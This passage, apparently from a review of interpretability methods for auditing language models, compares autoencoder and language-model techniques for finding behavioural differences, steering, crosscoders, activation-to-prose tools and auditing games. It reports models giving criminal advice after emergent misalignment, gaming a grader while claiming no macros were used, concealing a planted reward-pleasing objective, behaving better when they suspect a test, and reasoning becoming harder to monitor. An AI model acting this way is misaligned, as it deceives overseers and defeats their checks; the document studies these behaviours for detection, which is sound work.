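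The researchers saw a similar result when they sorted 1,000 written solutions to school mathematics problems. The embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. The autoencoder, restricted to features related to reasoning, grouped the solutions by how people had written them. One group used "First" and "Then", another linked its steps with "so" and "since", and a third went straight to the calculations.

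These comparisons are with embeddings, not with a language model that reads each text. A language model would almost certainly detect the repeated French phrase. Labelling methods also embed short labels written by a language model instead of the original texts, and those labels may already describe the repetition. The advantage matters most to an investigator who already knows what to search for and wants to search a large collection without paying for a language model to read it all.

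### Harmful advice and short answers

Kempf and colleagues used the same reader model and autoencoder as Jiang and colleagues, but with the more elaborate language-model pipeline described earlier. They compared two models at a time on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In two of their three experiments, one model was a copy of the other with a planted behaviour.

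The first planted behaviour was risky financial advice, which researchers had trained into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Training of this kind can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice. The table compares the two methods' wording for several behaviours that both reported across the three experiments, with each hypothesis's accuracy and frequency on new prompts:

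| Models compared | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with and without risky advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice (100%, 3.4%) | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often as an oversimplified or overconfident solution (96.5%, 17.2%) |
| Gemma with and without a hidden assumption | Gives much shorter responses with little detail (97.3%, 83.0%) | Gives shorter answers, often followed at once by the end-of-text marker (96.3%, 32.7%) |
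| Gemma with and without a hidden assumption | Repeats phrases, structures and ideas (94.1%, 13.6%) | Produces repetitive, nonsensical or overlong text (88.6%, 7.0%) |
| Two versions of Gemini | Uses tables to organise information (96.5%, 11.4%) | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables (95.7%, 9.2%) |
| Two versions of Gemini | Structures responses with headings and sections (70.0%, 87.4%) | Uses more headings and lists, especially in technical answers (78.7%, 72.4%) |

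The autoencoder's hypothesis about harmful advice applied to 86 of the 500 test pairs, against 17 for the language model's more direct one. Raters also found it more interesting (4.33 against 2.67). It may cover milder cases that the word "dangerous" excluded from the language model's hypothesis, or its wording may be loose enough to include advice that is odd but harmless. Reading the extra pairs would show whether the advice in them is harmful.

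Other autoencoder hypotheses about the Qwen model combined a behaviour with a grammatical detail. One was that the retrained model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Its accuracy was 91.1%, but the judge was instructed to split a hypothesis into criteria and prefer the response that met more of them, so a response could win because of its harmful advice even if its connecting words were ordinary. High accuracy for a compound hypothesis doesn't show that every part of it is true.

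Only the language-model method found that the retrained Qwen model's responses had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method missed this, even though the difference is visible at a glance. This is probably because the method records which features fire in a response, and no particular feature has to fire in a short one. A short response lacks many features that a longer one has, but their labels describe things like headings or examples, so a language model that reads them doesn't learn that the response is shorter. In the Gemma experiment, however, the autoencoder method did report shorter answers, apparently through features that respond near the end of a text.

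The language-model method was also the only one to report that the retrained Qwen model invented facts. This claim had an accuracy of 71.3% and a frequency of 39.1%, but as with the similar claim about Gemma, the judge could not look anything up. The autoencoder method found patterns closer to the training data, such as promoting aggressive, fast-growth strategies in business and finance.

### A hidden assumption that neither method found

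The second planted behaviour was assuming that the user is female. A team that included three of Kempf's co-authors had trained this into Gemma 2 9B for an earlier paper. Neither method reported it. Kempf and colleagues first checked that the training had worked by asking questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", and the model did make the assumption. So either the methods had missed it in the responses to the WildChat prompts, or those responses rarely contained it.

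To find out which, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the 1,000 prompts for how likely each was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They collected 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the original and the retrained model, and had two Gemini models judge whether each response assumed a female user. The original and retrained models both did so less than 7% of the time, with no statistically significant difference. Overall, the original model made the assumption slightly more often, the opposite of what the training should have caused. A second test, on 513 top-rated prompts from a pool of almost 20,000, gave much the same result.

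Kempf and colleagues write that the model never verbalised the assumption on their data, but their examples suggest that it did in rare cases. When they asked the retrained model for an article on staying safe in Morocco, about 30% of its responses assumed a female reader, with advice such as "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress". For most other prompts the rate was close to zero.

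The judges were not reliable here either. Two responses about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", in nearly the same words. One judge classified the first as assuming a female user and the second as neutral. The measured rates are therefore rough, but a large difference between the models would probably still have shown up.

Rarity alone might not have hidden the assumption. If the assumption had shown in half of the retrained model's responses to the 57 suitable prompts, it would have appeared in about 3% of all responses, close to the frequency of the harmful-advice hypothesis that the language-model method did find. The larger problem was that the two models' responses hardly differed in this respect, even on suitable prompts, so a better labelling model or a larger autoencoder would have had little to find. More questions about clothes might have revealed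 the assumption, but an investigator would think to ask them only after suspecting something about gender.

### Tables, pipe characters and abstraction level

Kempf and colleagues' third comparison, which had no planted behaviour, was between the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two versions differed mainly in style. Both methods found that the preview version used more tables and headings. The language-model method also described the stable version as favouring continuous, narrative prose. The autoencoder method found more mathematical notation in the preview version. The language-model method captured this only indirectly, through hypotheses about formatting that the stable version lacked.

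In all three experiments, the language-model hypotheses were more abstract than the autoencoder hypotheses, as with "uses tables" and "pipe and hyphen characters". The language-model hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 on the five-point abstraction scale, and the autoencoder hypotheses averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. The gap was widest for Gemma, at 4.17 against 2.71. The autoencoder's scores also varied more, since its lists mixed statements about single characters with statements about a model's behavior. Its main hypothesis about harmful advice scored 5, so a feature-based method can produce abstract descriptions, though less consistently.

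The two methods' hypotheses were similar overall in accuracy and frequency. For the two models with planted behaviours, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. For Gemini, where the differences were subtler, the average fell to 72.3% for the autoencoder method and 63.4% for the language-model method. Choosing at random would give 50%, so many of the language model's hypotheses about Gemini can't have helped much to tell the versions apart. The autoencoder's hypotheses about Gemma had a higher average frequency, 61.4% compared with 48.4% for the language model's, but this average covers only 15 hypotheses, although the researchers set the method to produce 40. A larger share of the language model's hypotheses passed the initial check against the responses they came from.

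The researchers also tried a method that compares the models' predictions token by token. It gives both models the same partial response and scores each position:

score = KL ÷ (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. H₁ and H₂ measure how spread out each model's probabilities are. Dividing by their sum lowers the score where both models spread probability over many tokens, so the highest scores tend to go to positions where each model strongly favors a different token. The researchers had each model continue the text 20 times from each of the highest-scoring positions. In a response to a request for an anniversary message, the preview version always continued with a Markdown heading and the stable version with bold text. Nearly all the differences were formatting choices like this one. Methods that start from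 single tokens seem prone to finding small formatting differences, even when they don't use an autoencoder.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Jiang and colleagues' results are closer to Kempf and colleagues' than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues concluded that autoencoders find larger differences than language models, while Kempf and colleagues concluded that a simple language-model method is competitive. Autoencoders had their clearest advantages when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues didn't try. When Jiang and colleagues compared two models, they also found similar pass rates for both methods, and they note that language models remain useful for such comparisons.

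Kempf and colleagues also compared the autoencoder with a stronger baseline. The earlier clustering baseline assigned every difference to one of ten clusters and named each cluster after the five descriptions nearest its centre. This could produce vague hypotheses that combined several traits. One hypothesis about Grok-4 combined vivid metaphors, comments on its own creative process, and its intentions and feelings, and scored only 2.7 points. The newer pipeline doesn't fix the number of clusters and drops those that don't clearly point to one model.

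The choice of measure also matters. Jiang and colleagues used the difference in rates, which would give a low score to a rare but reliable finding such as the harmful advice.

A method's average depends on how many hypotheses it reports. Jiang and colleagues asked for at most 10, while Kempf and colleagues asked the autoencoder method for 40, to match the output of their language-model pipeline. Suppose a method finds ten differences averaging 25 points and thirty more averaging 5 points. Reporting all forty instead of only the first ten lowers its average from 25 points to 10, even though the longer list contains everything in the shorter one.

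Kempf and colleagues gave the reader model the user's prompt as well as the response. This should have helped the autoencoder method, so it is unlikely to explain why the method lost its lead. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The newer experiments are more relevant to comparing two models, but only the earlier ones apply to finding what makes one model unusual among ten.

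### Strategy and wording in Diplomacy

Yan and colleagues looked for changes in one model during training, using game records far longer than a chat response. They tested hypotheses from three sources: the language-model summariser, single features, and groups of related features. Three developers of the Diplomacy software first rated each hypothesis on whether it was helpful and whether they could apply it to new examples. Later tests measured whether a hypothesis helped a language model or a person distinguish between play from early and late in training.

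| Source of hypotheses | Helpful (0–1) | Interpretable (0–1) | Counted as significant in the automated test | Above baseline in the human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |

The experts clearly preferred the summariser's hypotheses and the grouped features to single features. The difference between the top two, 0.90 and 0.85, is small. Three people rated 14 summariser hypotheses, so it corresponds to about two of 42 ratings.

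In the automated test, a judge received two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from the first five training batches and one from the last five, and had to decide which came later. The judge did this once without a hypothesis and once with one. Among the hypotheses from the best grouped features, one about the player correcting itself mid-thought raised accuracy by 53 percentage points, and one about a Napoleonic or imperial persona raised it by 47.

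A 250-token excerpt is about 0.5% of a game, which favours behaviours that fit into a sentence or two. A royal title can be spotted in a single message, but a peace proposal and the attack that follows may not fit into one excerpt, and "collapses less often in the first years" describes the course of a whole game. Yan and colleagues agree that short excerpts particularly disadvantage the summariser's hypotheses. They didn't repeat the test with longer excerpts, so the 21% figure is weak evidence of how many of these hypotheses are true.

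Another problem is how the researchers chose the excerpts. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, they picked a late excerpt in which it appeared and a random early excerpt. Suppose royal titles appeared in 10% of excerpts throughout training. The late excerpt would always contain a title, and the early one would lack it 90% of the time. A judge given only the hypothesis "royal titles increase" would be right in those cases and in about half of the rest, for an accuracy of 95%. A hypothesis can therefore pass because the excerpt was chosen to fit it, even if the behaviour never changed.

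The same choice may explain why the three judges, which came from different model families, agreed much more when they had a hypothesis. Their agreement rose from 0.04 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a genuine shared signal, but agreement would also rise if all three judges could see which excerpt contained the behaviour.

Better evidence of change is that the researchers selected the features because their activity rose or fell with the training step, and that counts of related keywords confirmed the trend for the imperial persona. The researchers also ran the test with both excerpts chosen at random. Hypotheses from the summariser then raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points, and those from features by 7.0. With selected excerpts, the averages were 8.3 and 8.0. These averages are hard to reconcile with the large gap in the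 pass rates.

Yan and colleagues use "significant" to mean "interpretable and predictively useful", not statistically significant. Their results table marks improvements with a p-value below 0.05, the usual statistical threshold. All three examples for grouped features have that mark, but none of the three for single features or the three for the summariser do. The summariser's p-values run from 0.65 to 0.75. Yan and colleagues count exactly three of the summariser's hypotheses as significant, so if these are the same three, none of them was statistically significant by the usual standard.

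The p-values also don't fit the stated 50 pairs of excerpts. A hypothesis about challenging Germany raised the judge's accuracy by 20 points, which on 50 pairs is a net gain of ten correct answers. Even if the hypothesis had changed all 50 answers, 30 for the better and 20 for the worse, the p-value would be about 0.20, not the reported 0.65. These examples may rest on fewer pairs, or the researchers may have adjusted the p-values for the number of hypotheses they tested. Either way, the 21% and 45% are not shares of statistically significant results. The strongest grouped features clearly helped the judge, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

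People found the task harder. Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, or about 15 per hypothesis. Features about dividing the map into spheres of influence and about imperial roleplay raised accuracy by 52 and 35 points. A feature about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. The only summariser hypothesis that helped was an increasing focus on opposing Germany, which raised accuracy by 41 points. A reader can often recognise this from a single message.

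On average, hypotheses from the grouped features raised accuracy by 9 points, and the summariser's lowered it by about 17. However, all 18 results appear to be measured against the same baseline of about 48%, even though the volunteers had judged each hypothesis's own excerpts without help. A hypothesis with easy excerpts would therefore look useful even if it didn't help. The counts are also small enough that, if the source of a hypothesis made no difference, the summariser would still have had at most one success about 12% of the time.

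Two of the summariser's worst results were for behaviours that were supposed to decrease. For "Decreasing Tool Friction", which concerns trouble with the game's software, every answer was wrong, which would rarely happen by random guessing with more than a few answers. Some volunteers may have picked the excerpt that showed the trouble, forgetting that this should be the earlier excerpt. Wording such as "early games contain more tool errors" would avoid this confusion.

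### How much of a model's behaviour the methods cover

Jiang and colleagues measure what they call coverage, the share of responses in which at least one hypothesis applies to the target model and to none of the others. The autoencoder method did better on coverage when comparing many models, and similarly or slightly worse when comparing two. Coverage measures how many responses the hypotheses distinguish, not how many of the model's behaviours the method has found. A single common habit, such as Grok-4's closing offers, can cover nearly half of all responses even if the method misses twenty rare habits.

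Planted behaviours offer a more direct test, but Kempf and colleagues had only two. Both methods found the harmful advice and missed the assumption about gender, so these cases don't favour either method. The unplanted findings are more informative. The autoencoder method missed a sevenfold change in length, and the Diplomacy summariser largely missed the imperial persona, so using both methods finds more than using either alone.

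The overlap between two lists can sometimes be used to estimate how many differences both methods have missed. If one method finds 20 real differences, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30, and the two methods have found 25 of them. The calculation assumes that each method is as likely to find a difference the other missed as one the other found. That assumption fails here because both methods work from the same responses and use a Gemini model to write their hypotheses. They will tend to miss the same differences, which makes the estimate too low. In the Gemma experiment, comparing the two lists would have given no hint of the assumption about gender.

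## What activations can show that transcripts do not

In the experiments that compare the two methods, both worked only from the target's text. An investigator who has the target's weights can also look for information that the model computes but never writes, and change the activations to see whether the behaviour changes.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The answers alone can't show whether the model could no longer identify the right option or was withholding it. The researchers found a feature related to refusal that drew the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing this feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the model could evidently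 still work out most of the answers.

### Steering as a causal test

Changing behaviour in this way is called steering. While the model runs, software adds a multiple of a feature's direction **d** to the activation **x** at a chosen layer:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. If **x** is (3, 4) and **d** is (1, 0), then α = 2 changes **x** to (5, 4), and α = −3 changes it to (0, 4), which removes the feature. The later layers use the altered activation, and the researcher compares the text the model writes with and without the change.

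Researchers can amplify a feature in a well-behaved model to test whether it can produce a behaviour, and suppress it in a model that already shows the behaviour to test whether the behaviour depends on it. A model can usually reach the same behaviour in several ways, so a feature that passes only the first test may play no part in the case under investigation. Strong steering in almost any direction disrupts a model, so researchers limit the strength and compare the effect with that of steering in random directions.

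An investigator can't use a reader model's features to run this test on the target. A direction in Llama's activations has no defined meaning in Grok's, which may not contain the same number of values. A behaviour label such as "flatters the user" is only an idea for a direction. To build the direction, the investigator needs access to the target's activations, so that they can subtract the average on neutral examples from the average on flattering ones.

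Without access to the model's activations, the investigator can still edit the prompt, as in the experiment that renamed the parameters of an animation script. This is also a causal test, but it shows only which words in the prompt affect the model's output, not what the model computes from them.

### A feature behind broad misconduct

Steering has helped to explain emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one subject to others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in one field such as health or law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

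Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct, the researchers measured how much the average activation of each of their autoencoder's 2.1 million units rose after the extra training. They selected 1,000 units with large increases, steered the original GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that caused the most misconduct while leaving no more than 10% of responses incoherent. Suppressing these units in the misaligned copies also reduced misconduct, which makes it less likely that they only looked effective by chance.

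The most effective feature fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. One of these led to factual errors, while the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors.

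These results suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the villains, because they are likely to give such advice. The model then takes on their other behavior too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misconduct rates in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

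The toxic persona feature also became more active before misconduct appeared in an evaluation. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on either health advice or code, mixing good and bad examples. Misconduct first appeared in their evaluation when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already substantially more active at 5%. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the same evaluation, although the feature was more active. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive, which the main evaluation had missed.

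Someone reading transcripts would have found part of this. Harmful advice is easy to recognise, and both methods detected it in the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The persona was sometimes visible in text too. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of them mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their chain of thought. The activations also provided a cause that the researchers could test and an earlier signal.

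The researchers had that signal because they already knew which of 2.1 million units to watch, having found it with prompts chosen to reveal the misconduct. When they repeated the ranking using only the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, and an investigator reading those 100 labels might well have noticed them. But the researchers don't know how well the steering step would work for an unknown behaviour, because it requires knowing what to measure, and they describe their own case as relatively straightforward.

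### Comparing two models' activations

Wang and colleagues could use one autoencoder throughout because their models were all copies of GPT-4o. For unrelated models, researchers can train a crosscoder, an autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models at once as they process the same text. Each unit has one direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two directions show which model the unit belongs to:

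R = length in A ÷ (length in A + length in B)

A unit with R near 0.5 is shared, and one with R near 1 is almost exclusive to model A. The training loss favours shared units because a unit that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both, which is a drawback when looking for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve some units for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other. In a test on artificial data with known differences, this design found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but usually also raised more false alarms.

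Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models: Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from web pages and chats. These are some of the exclusive features they found, with the effects of steering:

| Model | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like text about Tiananmen Square, a topic the model normally refuses to discuss | A more truthful answer |
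| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly by making it up |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

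To test whether each feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. A judge compared the results and gave every feature in the table the maximum score for exclusivity. They also steered Llama and Qwen with the two ideological features on 30 prompts each, and each feature strongly affected its own model but barely affected the other. On prompts about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

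Retraining gave less consistent results. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Llama–Qwen crosscoders, varying the random start or the share of reserved units. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in two or three. An investigator who trains only one crosscoder could miss a real difference between the models because of the random start.

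Most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the interesting ones by filtering the automatic labels for potential concerns and then steering the model with them. Some features with clear labels, including one in Qwen about the banned religious movement Falun Gong, had no consistent effect when steered. Anthropic has since reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, which could reduce the number of candidates to test. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the ideological features in the table, but not the copyright one.

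Comparing responses could probably also have found the censorship and the copyright refusals, if the prompts had included the right questions. A crosscoder doesn't need the model to write about a topic, because its features can fire while the model processes somebody else's text. That might help with a model like the Gemma version whose hidden assumption about its users rarely showed in its responses. However, the Gemma case would require comparing a model with a retrained copy of itself, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with that in early attempts.

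A feature can be exclusive to one model even if other models have information about the same idea. Llama presumably has information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but no direction in its activations closely matches Qwen's.

### Turning activations into prose

Autoencoders and crosscoders can describe an activation only with the units in their dictionary. A natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the blackmail example near the start, replaces the list of active units with a passage of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Each round of training works as follows:

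1. The verbaliser receives an activation **x** in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing **x**, and produces its own version **x̂**.
3. Software computes the squared error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖².
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.
5. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

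The researchers measure progress by dividing a tool's error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. The tools they evaluate score 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The reward doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true or readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. Some early runs did produce garbled text that still improved the reconstruction. To prevent this, the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what it imagines a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first train both copies on these summaries. They then test for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstruction gets only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

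An investigator can also steer a model by editing the description of an activation. In one experiment, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting activations to Claude's activation at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random direction instead had less effect.

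This is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, because the edit contained neither a particular number nor the word "odd". However, small changes to the prompt altered Claude's answers, and the original behaviour did not appear reliably through Anthropic's public interface. In another experiment, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time and sometimes produced strange sentences.

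### Evaluation awareness that the model does not write down

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test less informative. If the model writes that it suspects a test, readers of the transcript can take this into account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't write so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an automatic grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

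The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspected one, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurements changed as expected.

In the first check, they compared tests with real use, and the tool flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. In the second, they built a steering direction by subtracting Claude's activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt that told Claude it was being tested. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added this direction, and fell when they subtracted it. In the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, Claude turned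 a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The steering check is weaker than it looks, because any tool that can read activations should report something about tests after researchers add a direction that represents being tested, whether or not the model would have had the thought by itself. The difference from real use could also come from the format of exam questions, which the verbaliser could pick up without Claude having drawn any conclusion. The researchers designed their grader to exclude descriptions that mention only the format. The realistic rewrites address this problem most directly, but they gave the noisiest results. Still, a tool that mentioned tests at random wouldn't produce this pattern across all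 three checks.

The exact percentages mean little because small grading errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each. The tool also misses suspicions that Claude states in writing. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote about its suspicions more often than the tool detected them, because the 50 tokens described usually came from other parts of a long response. Even the descriptions of tokens near the written suspicions didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurements only to compare evaluations or conditions.

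They acknowledge that asking the model "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" might work too. They object that the question could prompt the model to reconsider the whole conversation and find clues it had not used earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish how much better the tool does in practice.

An earlier case suggests that such awareness can change behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers steered the model against evaluation awareness, it misbehaved roughly 8% of the time, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Nanda's team. The original transcripts did not contain this misbehaviour, so reading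 them more carefully could not have revealed it.

### When the descriptions are wrong

The verbaliser is a language model, and its output includes fabricated details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it produced a claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the passage didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training.

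Reading the text can't confirm a claim about what the model was thinking, as it can a claim about the text itself. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. A careful reader could spot the contradiction, but the verbaliser's descriptions also presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. If the verbaliser can invent a historical source, it could also invent a motive, perhaps by inferring a plausible one that the activation doesn't contain. A simple weighted sum of numbers is much less able to do this.

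The researchers respond that claims about the general theme of a text are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims are still related to the subject. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and treat them as hypotheses to confirm by other means, such as steering, autoencoder features or a search of the training data.

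This advice is sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for it comes from claims about the text. Nobody knows whether claims about motives follow the same pattern. Repetition is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because nearby tokens have similar activations and the same verbaliser describes them all. If the verbaliser tended to report suspicion everywhere, that error would be repeated too. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries used at the start of training add unknown biases, which could include this one. For evaluation awareness, the comparison with real use provides some protection, because a verbaliser that always reported suspicion would also have flagged ordinary coding sessions. A claim about the motive behind a single action still needs a separate test.

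### Why transcripts may become less informative

Reading transcripts works well as long as models write down most of what matters. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards immediate safety work partly because it expects models to write down less of what matters. More of a model's thinking may happen internally instead of in its written reasoning.

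Lindsey cites two recent models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's for telling what the model is doing. The card reports this under non-adversarial conditions, separately from tests of whether the model can evade a monitor, so the decline doesn't depend on an attempt to hide anything.

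OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes in design. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states more cautiously that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

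The result for Mythos 5.2 shows what reasoning could be missing from its transcripts but not how much is missing, because a model that can solve a problem without writing its reasoning may still write it when given the chance. The result for Astra is closer to a direct measurement of how much is missing. It also comes from a different company, which matters because Lindsey's update argues for the work of Lindsey's own team.

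The decline affects written reasoning more than the rest of a transcript. If an agent deletes a file or a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the transcript will still show it. The model's reasons and suspicions are more likely to be missing, and a reader model wouldn't be able to recover them from the text.

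## Whether activation tools help an investigator who can already read the transcripts

A target model's activations can contain information that its transcripts lack, but an investigator who can read the model's responses, question it and edit its prompts might find the same behaviour without examining the activations. Researchers use auditing games to measure how much activation tools help. One team plants a behaviour in a model and usually trains the model to deny it. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then try to identify it, some with activation tools and some without, and the researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

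### A model trained to please its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a game played by four teams of people. The target was a language model with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train language models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

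*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success to inspecting the features that fired. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success on this task has depended crucially on access to the target's training data. The result therefore doesn't show how much the teams learned from the activations rather than from the training data.

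People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have since used AI agents as investigators, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the test models. In the same project, agents played the reward-model game with sparse autoencoders. They succeeded when the autoencoder's training text included the documents about the Oxford study, and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

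They repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text. Agents that could chat with the target and use a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, identified the root cause without seeing any training data. A typical agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found autoencoder descriptions that called this a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

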